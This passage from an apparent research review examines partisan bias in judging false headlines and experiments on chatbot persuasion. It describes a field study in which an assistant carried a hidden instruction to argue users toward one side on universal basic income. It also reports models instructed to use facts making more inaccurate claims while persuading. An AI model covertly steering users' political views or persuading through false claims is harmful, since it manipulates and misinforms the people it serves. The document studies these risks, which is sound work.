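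Stagnaro and colleagues designed their study to answer this objection. They recruited 2,355 people from a panel that samples US households at random, and one of the original researchers agreed beforehand that the panel was representative enough. Participants saw the original numbers, attached to one of five issues: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics, but numeracy didn't widen this partisan gap. The same increase in numeracy raised the chance of a correct answer by 11.1 points when the result was welcome and 11.0 points when it was unwelcome. On gun control, the issue in the original experiment, the partisan gap was 19 points among people below the median in numeracy and 2 points among those above it, though chance could explain this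 difference.

This is much stronger evidence than the original, because the sample was twice as large and the researchers registered their analysis in advance. The 9.3 points aren't directly comparable with Kahan and colleagues' 25 and 45, which describe fairly committed partisans rather than the average participant. A separate study, *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy*, similarly found that more numerate people made smaller errors overall, but that their errors leaned towards their own attitude about as much as other people's did.

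Stagnaro and colleagues also asked whether prior beliefs explained the partisan gap. People were 6 points more likely to be right when the answer matched what they already believed about the issue. Allowing for this reduced the effect of political identity only from 9.3 to 8.1 points. Stagnaro and colleagues take this as support for some form of motivated thinking. That seems reasonable but not certain, because a survey question measures a prior imperfectly, and whatever it misses would still show up as an effect of identity.

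Even if numeracy leaves the gap unchanged, the difficulty of the task may still affect its size. *Motivated Numeracy*, a conference poster by Lindholm, Isohanni and Svenson (2023), reports that people's first conclusions from numerical data leaned towards their ideology, and that this bias dropped significantly when the researchers simplified the problem. This makes sense if people fall back on what they expect or want to be true when they can't easily work out the answer.

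### Rating headlines

Pennycook and Rand (2019), in *Lazy, not biased*, used false news to test the two views, with 3,446 American online workers across two studies. Participants rated the accuracy of true and false headlines, laid out as Facebook posts, on a four-point scale. Equal numbers of the political headlines favoured Democrats and Republicans. Participants then took a seven-question version of the Cognitive Reflection Test and said whether they preferred Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump.

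If people use reflection to defend their own side, those with high test scores should have been more inclined to believe false headlines that favoured it. This table gives the correlations with test scores. "Discernment" is the difference between a person's ratings of true and false headlines.

| Group | Belief in false headlines, own side | Belief in false headlines, other side | Discernment, own side | Discernment, other side |
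|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, Clinton supporters | −0.25 | −0.16 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Study 1, Trump supporters | −0.08 | −0.12 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Study 2, Clinton supporters | −0.20 | −0.21 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Study 2, Trump supporters | −0.14 | −0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Every correlation in the first column is negative, whereas Kahan's view predicts positive ones. The weakest, −0.08, is indistinguishable from zero, but that study included 317 Trump supporters, enough to make more than a slight positive correlation unlikely. More reflective people were also better at telling true headlines from false ones in every group, whichever side the headlines favoured. The relationship is modest, since even a correlation of 0.28 means test scores account for only about 8% of the variation in discernment.

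Pennycook and Rand then examined the headlines one at a time. A separate group had rated how plausible each one sounded and which party it favoured. Reflective people were less likely to believe implausible headlines and more likely to believe plausible ones. The plausibility of a headline strongly predicted how reflection affected belief in it, with correlations of about 0.8 for supporters of both candidates. How strongly a headline favoured one party barely predicted this effect. Pennycook and Rand concluded that people fall for false news "because they fail to think".

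They also tried to explain why Kahan's results differed. Thinking harder about climate science may not help someone who lacks the training to judge it, whereas ordinary knowledge is enough to doubt an absurd headline. They credited Kahan with also suggesting that a question about accuracy may make people unusually objective. Asking what they personally believed might have produced more partisan answers.

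### Correlation, ability and a narrow task

People who do well on trick questions may differ from others in many ways, so the correlations alone don't establish that thinking improves judgment. Pennycook and Rand found that the link with discernment held after they adjusted for age, gender, education and conservatism. In the first study, it also held when they excluded headlines that participants had seen before, so having seen the headlines can't fully explain it. But the Cognitive Reflection Test partly measures intelligence and skill with numbers. Four of the seven questions need no arithmetic, which reduces the overlap with numerical skill. Pennycook and Rand accept that they can't say whether the habit of thinking or the ability to do it matters more.

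Experiments that vary how much people think test causation more directly. *Beyond “fake news”* (Ross, Rand and Pennycook, 2021) cites two. In one, participants judged headlines under time pressure while doing a memory task. In the other, they were told to rely on emotion. In both, participants believed false headlines more, whichever party the headlines favoured. This is good evidence that preventing people from thinking causes errors, but weaker evidence that making them think more than usual would prevent errors, since people who already think briefly about a headline may gain little from thinking longer.

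Critics can also object that many false headlines are too implausible for even a loyal partisan to defend, and that motivated reasoning may need evidence that is open to interpretation. Ross and colleagues therefore added hyperpartisan headlines, which report a real event in a slanted way. One reported that Trump had said "Stupid Things On Fox" in an interview that did take place, but left out what he had said.

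The study had 1,973 participants in two samples. About half judged whether each headline described a real event accurately and without bias, and the others said whether they would share it. Reflective people were no more likely than others to accept false or slanted headlines that favoured their side. They were better at telling true headlines from false or slanted ones in most comparisons, and worse in none.

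This answers part of the objection. The study tested whether people recognise slant, but a partisan could recognise it, answer "no" to the question, and still come away thinking worse of the politician the headline attacked. Judging a headline also takes a few seconds and involves no argument, so neither headline study tested how people use reasoning to defend a view that somebody is challenging.

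### Telling true from false, and leaning to one side

Pennycook and Rand found that people were better at telling true headlines from false ones when the headlines favoured their own side, and took this as evidence against motivated reasoning. The most serious criticism is that people can be good at this and still show partisan bias by being too ready to believe anything that favours their party.

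Batailler, Brannon and colleagues, in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, separate the two with a method that psychologists first developed for studies of perception. It uses two numbers for each person: H, the share of true headlines they accept as true, and F, the share of false headlines they accept as true. From these it calculates:

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

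threshold: c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A higher d′ means the person is better at telling true headlines from false ones. A higher c means the person has a higher threshold for accepting any headline as true. Partisan bias is the difference between a person's thresholds for headlines that favour the other side and headlines that favour their own.

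A hypothetical voter accepts 84% of true headlines and 50% of false ones when they favour the voter's party, but 50% of true headlines and 16% of false ones when they favour the other party. Sensitivity is 1 in both cases, so comparing discernment would show no bias. But the voter's threshold for accepting a headline is −0.5 when it favours their own party and 0.5 when it favours the other, and they are about three times as likely to believe a false headline if it favours their own party.

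When Batailler and colleagues reanalysed Pennycook and Rand's data in this way, they found that more reflective people were better at telling true headlines from false ones, as Pennycook and Rand had reported. People also had a lower threshold for accepting headlines that favoured their own side, and reflection did not change that difference. Reflective people were somewhat more likely to reject headlines overall, both true and false, although this was clear only in the second study and in the combined data.

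In *Partisan Bias in the Identification of Fake News* (2021), Gawronski uses Pennycook and Rand's own later summary of 14 studies, with 15,442 participants, to argue that partisan bias has a larger effect than lack of reflection. Whether a headline suited a person's politics had a standardised effect of about 0.70 on belief, while reflection had an effect of about 0.45 on discernment. Gawronski is right that the data contain a large partisan gap, but comparing the two figures doesn't show which cause matters more, because both depend on how the studies were designed. The first would grow if researchers chose more partisan headlines, and the second would grow if they recruited people who differed more in how reflective they were.

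Later studies confirm the partisan gap but give mixed support to the benefit of reflection. In *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025) asked 274 Americans to judge 80 political headlines, and 222 people, mostly British, to judge statements about Covid-19 vaccines. Scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test correlated with sensitivity at 0.30 and 0.32. Their correlations with partisan or attitude-based bias were 0.11 and −0.12, neither distinguishable from zero. A single study of this size could have missed a correlation of 0.2 in either direction, but the two estimates have opposite signs, so they give no reason to expect one.

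In *Author Correction*, Perez Santangelo and Solovey (2024) fixed the sign of one result in their study of political statements. Reviewers had approved the study's plan in advance. The corrected estimate of reflection's effect on partisan bias is 0.016, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.037, so any increase in bias must be very small. Reflection's effect on telling true from false was equally small and uncertain, while political agreement had a very clear effect on belief (0.663). The benefit of reflection may therefore depend on the material, since absurd headlines from fact-checking sites give careful readers something to notice that other political statements may lack.

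### Size, cause and the effect of reflection

The phrase "lazy, not biased" merges three questions: how large the partisan gap is, what causes it, and whether reflection widens it. The gap is too large for evaluators to ignore. It appears in the headline ratings, the vaccine study and the gun-control problem. Stagnaro and colleagues found no sign that numeracy widened the gap, but even they found one of 9.3 points.

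It is less clear why people have a lower threshold for believing claims that favor their own side. Loyalty would produce this gap, but so would different priors. Pennycook and Rand suggest that priors explain the gap in their data, and Gawronski agrees that it needn't come from motivated reasoning.

Hubeny and colleagues looked for the cause of bias in people's personalities. If bias protects a person's self-image or group membership, it should be stronger in people with low self-esteem or a strong need to belong. If it comes from firm priors, it should be stronger in overconfident people and weaker in those who readily admit they might be wrong. The researchers measured 15 traits and expected ten to be related to bias, but none was reliably related to it in both studies. This counts a little against both explanations, though a personality questionnaire is a very indirect test of either.

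On the third question, there is now fairly strong evidence that reflection doesn't generally widen the gap. Whether it narrows the gap depends on the scale. Suppose the invented voter becomes more reflective, so that sensitivity rises from 1 to 2 while both thresholds stay the same.

| Headlines accepted as true | True, own side | False, own side | True, other side | False, other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
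| Before | 84% | 50% | 50% | 16% |
| After | 93% | 31% | 69% | 7% |

The bias measured by thresholds hasn't changed, but the gap between the two sides has shrunk from 34 points to 24 for both true and false headlines, because people who can tell more easily what is true rely less on their partisan leaning. One researcher could therefore correctly report that reflection reduced the partisan gap, and another that it made no difference to bias. The percentages matter more to someone worried about how many falsehoods people believe, while the thresholds matter more to someone studying the psychology of bias.

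### Predictions for conversational AI

None of these experiments involved a conversation, so applying their results to chatbots is an inference. People reading a headline have to come up with their own reasons for believing or doubting it, while a chatbot supplies reasons and can answer objections as they arise.

If lack of thought explains who is persuaded, unreflective people should be the easiest to persuade of something false, whichever party it favours. When the AI has a good case, reflective people should move about as much as others, or more. If people reason to defend their party, the most reflective partisans should be the hardest to move towards the other side, because they can produce the best counterarguments, and easy to move further towards their own. An evaluation that averages over topics and sides would miss both patterns. To detect them, an evaluation should have the AI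 argue for each party's position, measure reflection before the conversation, and compare the effects among people with similar priors.

The headline results also suggest that reflection offers limited protection. Reflective people judged headlines by their plausibility, which worked because the false ones mostly sounded implausible. A language model can write a false claim that sounds reasonable and fits the rest of its output. Pennycook and Rand's analysis gives no reason to expect careful thinkers to reject such a claim, and careful thinkers might even accept it more readily than others. A test that uses crude falsehoods could therefore make reflective users look safer than they are.

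The two views also differ on when the quality of an argument matters. On the lack-of-thought view, strong arguments should be much more persuasive than weak ones among reflective people, with a smaller difference among people who hardly examine either. On Kahan's view, quality should matter mainly when the conclusion is unwelcome, since people don't look for flaws in arguments they are happy to accept. The debunking conversations about conspiracy theories worked much less well when the AI couldn't use evidence, so substance matters on average, but this result doesn't show for whom it matters. An evaluator could find out by randomly giving the AI either a sound argument or one with a known flaw, for both welcome and unwelcome conclusions.

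Some aids to thinking may reduce error whether people are lazy or biased. If bias shrinks when a numerical problem becomes simpler, as Lindholm and colleagues report, a chatbot that converts a confusing table into two percentages might reduce partisan error. A dishonest chatbot could use the same ability to show only the misleading comparison, 223 against 107, to people who would welcome the wrong answer.

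If people fall for bad arguments because they think too little, prompting them to stop and think should protect them from those arguments and leave good ones as persuasive as before. If they reason to defend their own side, a prompt should push partisans further apart on polarised subjects. The signal-detection results suggest something in between, where people judge what is true more accurately but favour their own side as much as before. However, most of this evidence compares people who are more or less reflective by habit, and an on-screen reminder may not have the same effect as a lifelong habit. In Tappin and McKay's experiments on party endorsements, effortful thinking alone did not make people rely on endorsements less.

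Evaluators who test such a prompt need to include true claims as well as false ones. Suppose two prompts each reduce people's acceptance of false claims that fit their existing beliefs from 50% to 31%. The first raises acceptance of true claims from 84% to 93%, so people are better at telling true from false. The second lowers it from 84% to 69%, so people are only more suspicious of everything. The two prompts would look equally good in a trial where the AI argues only for false claims.

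## Inattention inside the experiment, and persuasion by volume

Participants in a persuasion trial can be inattentive in three ways. They can ignore the conversation, answer the survey carelessly, or read everything the AI writes without asking whether it is true. The first two usually make the AI look less persuasive than it is, but the third may be part of why it persuades people.

### How inattention dilutes an effect

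An AI's messages can't change the mind of someone who doesn't read them. If a fifth of the treatment group ignore the conversation and the AI moves everyone else by 10 points, the trial will report:

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 points

People who read the conversation but answer the final question at random dilute the effect as much as people who ignore the conversation, because their answers average about 50 in both groups. If a fifth of participants ignore the conversation and, independently, a fifth answer at random, only 64% read it and answer properly, so a 10-point effect shrinks to 6.4 points.

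Careless answers also add noise. Suppose attentive people's ratings change with a standard deviation of 15 points, while the careless fifth of the sample pick a random number from 0 to 100 both times. The overall standard deviation rises to about 23, while the average effect falls from 10 points to 8. The trial then needs about 3.6 times as many participants to detect the effect just as reliably.

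Differences in attention can easily be mistaken for differences in priors or party loyalty. If 10% of one party's supporters ignore the conversation and 40% of the other's do, an AI that moves attentive people in both parties by 10 points will have an average effect of 9 points in the first party and 6 in the second.

### Why attention checks belong before the treatment

Berinsky, Margolis and Sances (2015), in *Methods to Identify Inattentive Respondents*, warn that cheap online surveys risk including "shirker respondents" and recommend questions called screeners to find them. A screener looks like an ordinary survey question, but its text tells the reader to give a particular answer whatever their opinion. Anyone who gives a different answer probably didn't read the question.

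A trial can produce a false effect if it instead checks attention after the conversation, by asking what the AI argued and dropping everyone who gets it wrong. Suppose the treatment and control groups each contain 100 opponents who rate a policy at 30 and 100 supporters who rate it at 70. The chatbot changes nobody's mind, but it annoys half the opponents in the treatment group, who skim its messages and fail the check. Everyone in the control group passes a question about their chat on travel. After the exclusions, the treatment group averages 56.7 and the control group 50, so the estimated effect is 6.7 points.

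Adjusting for the first rating would fix this example, because the people who failed differed from the others only in that rating. The adjustment wouldn't help if they were also more stubborn than other people with the same rating. The effect on the more persuadable participants would then be reported as if it applied to everyone.

A check before random assignment avoids the problem, because the conversation can't influence who passes. The *Levers* experiments on political persuasion used a short writing task for this. Between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants still left after assignment, depending on the experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore repeated their analyses assuming that these people's attitudes hadn't changed, and the main results held.

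In two of the trials against expert humans, dropout was lower in the AI and control groups than in the human-persuader groups. Hackenburg and colleagues calculated bounds to account for this. If 97% of people finish in one group and 95% in another, a researcher can estimate the effect twice, once without the roughly 2% of the first group who gave the highest final ratings and once without the roughly 2% who gave the lowest, and report both results. AI was still more persuasive than humans under the less favourable assumption.

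Evaluators can also measure attention without excluding anyone. They can show all participants the same short news item before assignment, ask factual questions about it, and compare the persuasive effect on those who got more answers right with the effect on those who got fewer. Survey researchers who have done this generally found larger effects among people who did well. If an AI has no effect even on them, inattention probably isn't the reason. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attention, though, because attentive people may also differ in age or other ways.

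The effect on attentive people better measures how persuasive an AI's arguments can be, but it is less representative of ordinary life, where nobody pays people to read them. Evaluators should report both this effect and the effect on everyone who entered the trial.

### Automated respondents

Some survey participants are bots. A simple bot that clicks at random dilutes the measured effect, as a careless person does. A bot built on a language model can hold a conversation and pass many attention checks, and it may report an opinion change of any size, in either direction. If a tenth of the sample are bots that report moving 30 points and the human participants move 10, the measured average shift is 12 points.

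Attention and bot checks can exclude a substantial share of participants. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) recruited 2,361 Americans for one experiment and 1,555 for another, and excluded 13% and 9% of them, respectively, for failing these checks. In the expert-human trials, Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting for everyone to keep AI-written text out of the conversations. This makes it harder for participants to use a chatbot's replies as their own, but it wouldn't stop a program that types its responses.

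### Answers given to please

Demand effects usually push the result up, so they can hide dilution from inattention. If a fifth of participants ignore a conversation that moves everyone else 10 points, the average shift is 8 points. If politeness then adds 2 points to the average, the measured effect is 10 points, which matches the effect on attentive people only by coincidence.

A direct test of whether participants want to please the researcher is to tell a random half of them what the researcher hopes to find. If they do want to please, that half should move further towards it. Orchinik and Rand did something similar in their second experiment, where some participants saw a screen that warned about manipulation and told them exactly which answer the AI had instructions to argue for. They moved 3.5 points less than people who saw no warning. This is evidence against a strong wish to give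 the AI's answer, but it isn't decisive, because participants may have guessed from the warning that the researchers wanted them to resist.

Experiments can also discourage polite agreement by making it cost money. In the charity trial, participants could keep a £1 bonus or give any part of it to Save the Children. Hackenburg and colleagues found that, compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. A pound is a small sum, but someone who only wanted to seem agreeable could have praised the charity and kept the money.

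Politeness should distort comparisons between persuaders less than it distorts the overall effect. When two versions of an AI argue openly for the same policy, politeness should add roughly the same amount to both scores, so subtracting one from the other removes most of it.

### More claims, and more of them false

The *Levers* study made many comparisons of this kind in three experiments covering 19 language models and 707 political issues. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave the AI one of eight instructions. The plainest only told it to be as persuasive as possible, and moved people 8.3 points. The most effective told it to concentrate on facts and evidence, and moved them 10.6 points. Two well-known techniques, moral reframing (linking a policy to the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (starting by drawing out the listener's views), did worse than the plain instruction.

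The researchers then used GPT-4o to count the checkable claims in about 91,000 conversations, and a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. On a sample of 198 messages, the counts and ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

Most of the 466,769 claims were sound, with 81% scoring above 50 for accuracy. But telling the most persuasive models to use facts made them less accurate.

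| Model | Accurate claims when told to use facts | Accurate claims under other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts and fewer than 10 otherwise. A model that has to give 25 facts for one side of an argument may run out of good ones.

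Hackenburg and colleagues favour the explanation that the false claims accompanied the extra persuasion but did not cause it. Once they controlled for the total number of claims, conditions with more false claims were no more persuasive. They also told one model to make up information, and it did not become more persuasive. However, this instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so it is a weak test of whether lying increases persuasion.

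Even if the errors are only a by-product, there can be many of them. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instruction and training would produce an effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average. These conversations would contain 22.5 claims, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. That is about seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one. An evaluation that records only attitudes would give the same score to an AI that persuades with accurate information and an equally persuasive one that misinforms people.

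### How much the number of claims explains

In the *Levers* study, differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and 75% among models that had received their final training from their own developers.

The number of claims does not fully explain the gain from one training method. In this method, a second model read at least a dozen possible replies at each turn and chose the one it predicted would persuade best. With open models, this raised the persuasive effect by 2.3 points but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points each, those claims would account for about 0.35 points, so the rest of the gain must have come from something else, perhaps better-chosen claims.

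The expert-human trials produced a stronger correlation. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect (R² = 0.89). Counting only accurate claims reduced this to 75%. These figures describe group averages, and averaging removes most of the differences between individuals, so the number of claims can't be assumed to explain 89% of those differences. The groups also differed in much besides claims, including how long their messages were and how quickly they replied.

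An experiment in the second trial gave better evidence about cause. The AI normally wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while elite debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Hackenburg and colleagues held one version of the AI to the debaters' pace and length. Its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, to the same level as the coached debaters'. Participants' ratings of the strength of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, roughly twice as much as their ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood.

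The comparison with the debaters also shows the limits of counting claims. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies that they made between four and five afterwards. The slowed-down AI made more than twice as many and persuaded no better, so the debaters' claims seem to have been more persuasive on average. When Hackenburg and colleagues' model includes the slowed-down AI and holds the number of claims equal, it also puts human persuaders ahead, by 1.4 points, although the interval runs from −0.1 to 3.0.

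### Why more claims might persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three reasons why making more claims may be more persuasive, and conclude that their data can't distinguish between them. Each claim may add a little evidence, people may treat a long list of facts as a sign of a strong case, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person.

A Bayesian who hears several independent pieces of evidence multiplies their likelihood ratios. If 12 equally strong pieces move someone from 50% to 59.7%, which matches the effect of the slowed-down AI, 37 should move them to about 77%. The full-speed AI moved people about 14 points, equivalent to going from 50% to 64%. Attitude ratings aren't probabilities, so the comparison is rough, but the shortfall is large. It is still consistent with Bayesian updating if the claims overlap or the AI uses its best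 ones first. Bayesian updating also fits the finding that AI's lead over humans was larger among people who knew less about the issue, since more of the claims would have been new to them.

People may judge a case by the number of claims without weighing them at all. This shortcut makes some sense with a human speaker, because someone who can recall a dozen relevant facts has probably studied the subject, and a weak case would supply fewer facts. It fails with an AI that can list facts for either side. Speed may make the problem worse. A 14-minute conversation with 37 claims leaves about 23 seconds per claim, including the time to read it and type replies, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI's long, quick messages may have left people less opportunity to think of objections. However, opinions formed with little thought tend to fade faster, and the AI's effects didn't fade faster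 than those of human persuaders.

**Finding the right argument.** If each claim has a probability p of being the one that convinces a given person, the chance that at least one of n claims succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 9%, 12 claims would convince 68% of people and 37 would convince 97%. The second percentage is about 1.4 times the first, and the full-speed AI's effect was also about 1.4 times that of the slowed-down AI. This match is weak support, because p was chosen to fit and many other curves that level off would fit two numbers equally well.

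The results on personalisation count against this last explanation. If it were right, an AI that knew which argument would suit each person should be much more persuasive. In the *Levers* study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's initial rating and written reasons for it, and trained others on personal details such as age and party. On average, personalisation added only 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5. The models may have used the information badly, but a person's own stated reasons are about as good a guide to what would persuade them as an AI could get.

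Accumulated evidence and the shortcut both remain plausible, and an evaluator could tell them apart by varying the quality of the claims while keeping their number fixed. If 20 true but barely relevant facts persuade as well as 20 relevant ones, people are responding to the number of claims. Asking for a rating after every reply would help test whether a single argument convinced people, because their ratings would then jump once instead of moving in the many small steps expected from accumulated evidence.

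The risk depends on which explanation is right. If people respond mainly to the number of claims, anyone with a fluent model can persuade them, however weak the case. If people are adding up evidence, a persuader needs claims that at least seem relevant and true, and accurate information from elsewhere should counteract false claims. A benchmark should report how long each model's replies are, because otherwise it may rank models partly by how much they write.

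### Can people notice what is false?

The expert-human trials suggest that people rarely notice inaccurate claims in a conversation. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot.

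The correlation may understate what people noticed. Someone can doubt a figure without thinking their partner lied, and errors in the automated fact-checking would make any real relationship look weaker. But the two kinds of claim were about equally associated with persuasion, so any doubts people had don't seem to have protected them much.

This is a problem for accuracy prompts, which are short reminders to consider whether something is true. Researchers developed them mainly for social media, on the theory that people share false headlines because they aren't thinking about accuracy. A prompt can help if people would recognise the falsehood once they thought about it, so it relies on their existing ability to tell true from false, which signal detection theory calls sensitivity. If someone can't tell a chatbot's invented statistic from a real one, a reminder can only make them doubt both.

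Some evidence supports using accuracy prompts with AI-written text. Tech Policy Press' *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* summarises a review by the International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific body that studies threats to public information. The review found that giving people information in advance worked consistently across studies. This category includes short accuracy prompts, explanations of how AI systems produce text, and reminders that these systems make errors, so the result doesn't show what the prompts do on their own. Most of the studies also used fixed passages, which people can read at their own pace without a persuader answering their doubts.

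### Warning people that the AI may want to persuade them

Orchinik and Rand tested a warning that gives people a reason for doubt even if they can't spot an error. The warning was that language models can have motives other than accuracy, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may emphasise one side of an issue. It resembles the reminder about missing numbers in Enke's experiment, though it doesn't name any particular missing argument.

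In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The AI argued against each person's initial view, or for a randomly chosen side if that view was between 40 and 60. The warning reduced the shift towards the AI's side by 1.8 points in the first experiment and 3.2 in the second, though the interval for the second estimate just included zero. Telling people which side the AI would take made no detectable further difference.

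Combining the experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings cut persuasion by 48%, with an interval from 37% to 59%. The estimate is probably less certain than that interval suggests. When they averaged the reductions in points, they got 2.1, which is about a quarter of the 8.4-point average shift among people without a warning. The two methods weight the topics differently, and the 8.4 is itself very uncertain, with an interval from 0.5 to 16.3. Part of the 8.4 may also be regression to the mean, as in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, so the warning may have removed a larger share of the real effect. There is good evidence that the warning worked, but 48% is only a rough estimate of how much it reduced persuasion.

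The warning had no clear effect on general trust in generative AI, which fell by 0.8 points out of 100, with an interval that included zero. Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the protection was specific to political persuasion. But people can keep their general trust in AI and still discount everything a particular chatbot tells them. The experiments used political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, so they can't show whether warned participants became better at rejecting bad arguments or less willing to accept any argument. Orchinik and Rand note that the effect may differ when the AI corrects a factual error, as in the conversations about conspiracy theories.

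Other messages about AI have had less effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), participants read an AI-written message about one of four little-discussed policies, such as geoengineering or importing medicines. Some were told that an expert AI had written it, some were told that a human expert had, and some saw no label. Labelling the message as AI-generated didn't make it less persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison's general warning about bias made no detectable difference either.

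These results may differ because only one of the messages suggested an intent to manipulate. A label identifies the writer, and DiGiuseppe and Robison's general warning described bias as something developers try to prevent, but Orchinik and Rand's warning told people that somebody might have instructed the AI to manipulate them. The topics differed too, so this remains a guess until someone tests all three messages in the same trial. If it is right, a trial that doesn't disclose the AI's instructions will overestimate persuasion by a chatbot that openly campaigns for one side, but may be reasonably accurate for one that conceals its purpose.

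## From a survey effect to exposure in ordinary use

A company that wanted its chatbot to persuade people secretly wouldn't warn them, but the chatbot would still need an opening to raise the topic. A request for a lasagne recipe, for example, gives it no natural opening to argue about taxes. In a survey experiment, researchers create the opening by choosing the topic and paying people to discuss it.

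The political scientist John Zaller treated persuasion as two steps in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). People first have to receive a message, and can then accept or reject it. For a whole population, this gives:

average change = share who receive the message × average change among those who receive it

If a conversation moves people 10 points but only 2% of the population have it, the population average moves 0.2 points. In a survey experiment, nearly everyone assigned the message receives it, so the experiment measures only whether they accept it.

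Multiplying a survey effect by a realistic rate of exposure doesn't always give the effect in ordinary use. Velez and colleagues note that people who bring up politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, and that engaged people tend to be the hardest to persuade. Suppose a political conversation with a chatbot would move the engaged half of the population 4 points and the other half 16. A survey experiment would find an average effect of 10 points. If 20% of the engaged half and 2% of the other half have that conversation in ordinary life, 11% of the population is exposed, and multiplying gives an average change of 1.1 points across the population. The true change is 0.56 points, about half as much, because most of the people exposed are hard to persuade.

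### A chatbot with a hidden instruction

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla's field experiment measured both steps in the same people. The researchers emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled to use an AI assistant built for the study to resemble commercial ones. For four weeks, the researchers paid participants to use it for tasks such as planning trips, so they would get used to it before any persuasion began. Their average trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

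The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups for eight weeks:

- **Control (1,106 people):** the ordinary assistant.
- **Stealth (1,422 people):** the same assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions attached.
- **Single conversation (632 people):** the ordinary assistant, then one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

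Velez and colleagues chose basic income, a topic that should have favoured the persuader. Politicians give it little attention, so few Americans are likely to have firm views, and it has some appeal in both parties. It also bears on jobs, money and automation, which people already discuss with chatbots. The hidden instruction told the assistant to wait for a natural opening, explain the idea and add one or two sentences for or against it, at most once per conversation. Participants could talk about whatever they liked, and earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

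The topic still came up less often than the researchers had expected. After five weeks, the assistant had mentioned basic income to only a third of the stealth group. The researchers then added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page for users in all three groups. By the end, 60% of the stealth group had seen a mention. At the earlier pace, reaching that share would have taken 11 more weeks. Overall, the assistant raised basic income in about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations.

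At the end, 2,566 people answered three questions about basic income, which the researchers combined into an index. Inside the survey, the single-conversation group then had a conversation about basic income, while everyone else had one about autumn. Everyone then answered the same questions again.

| Difference from people who met no persuasion | Eight weeks of hidden arguments | One overt conversation |
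|---|---|---|
| Attitude index, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| The same change on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Support for $1,500 a month, as a yes-or-no question | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Sense that the assistant was trying to persuade, in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |

The overt conversation had about ten times the effect of the hidden arguments. The estimated effect of the hidden arguments is only just distinguishable from zero. Its 95% confidence interval runs from almost exactly 0 to 0.069, and the interval for the yes-or-no question runs from −1.6 to 3.7 percentage points. Seven weekly surveys during the treatment showed no detectable effect.

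### Counting people who never met the message

The 0.034 figure is an intent-to-treat effect. It compares everyone assigned to the stealth assistant with everyone who wasn't, including the many people in the stealth group who never saw an argument about basic income. It uses the full groups because random assignment makes only those comparable. People who saw an argument had talked more about jobs and money, and may have held different views to begin with.

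Researchers estimate the effect on people who received the message by dividing the intent-to-treat effect by the amount that assignment raised the rate of receiving it. Suppose half the group receives the message because of the assignment and moves by 0.07, while the other half doesn't receive it and doesn't move. The group average is then 0.035, and dividing by one half gives 0.07. Statisticians call this the complier average causal effect, because it describes people who receive the message if assigned to it and otherwise don't.

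In the experiment, assignment raised the share of people who had at least one conversation arguing the intended side by 51 percentage points. This is lower than the 60% who saw any mention because the assistant sometimes hedged, especially when it was instructed to argue against basic income. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives about 0.067, and Velez and colleagues report 0.068 from the unrounded figures, with an interval from 0 to 0.136.

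The calculation assumes that the hidden instruction affected attitudes only through conversations that argued the intended side. If the hedged mentions also changed attitudes, the calculation attributes that change to the wrong people and overstates the effect. Dividing by 60% instead would give about 0.057.

Limited exposure explains only part of the difference between stealth and overt persuasion. About half the stealth group received the argument, which accounts for a factor of two. The views of those who did receive it shifted about a fifth as much as those of people in the overt conversation, which accounts for the rest.

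### Why the hidden arguments did so little

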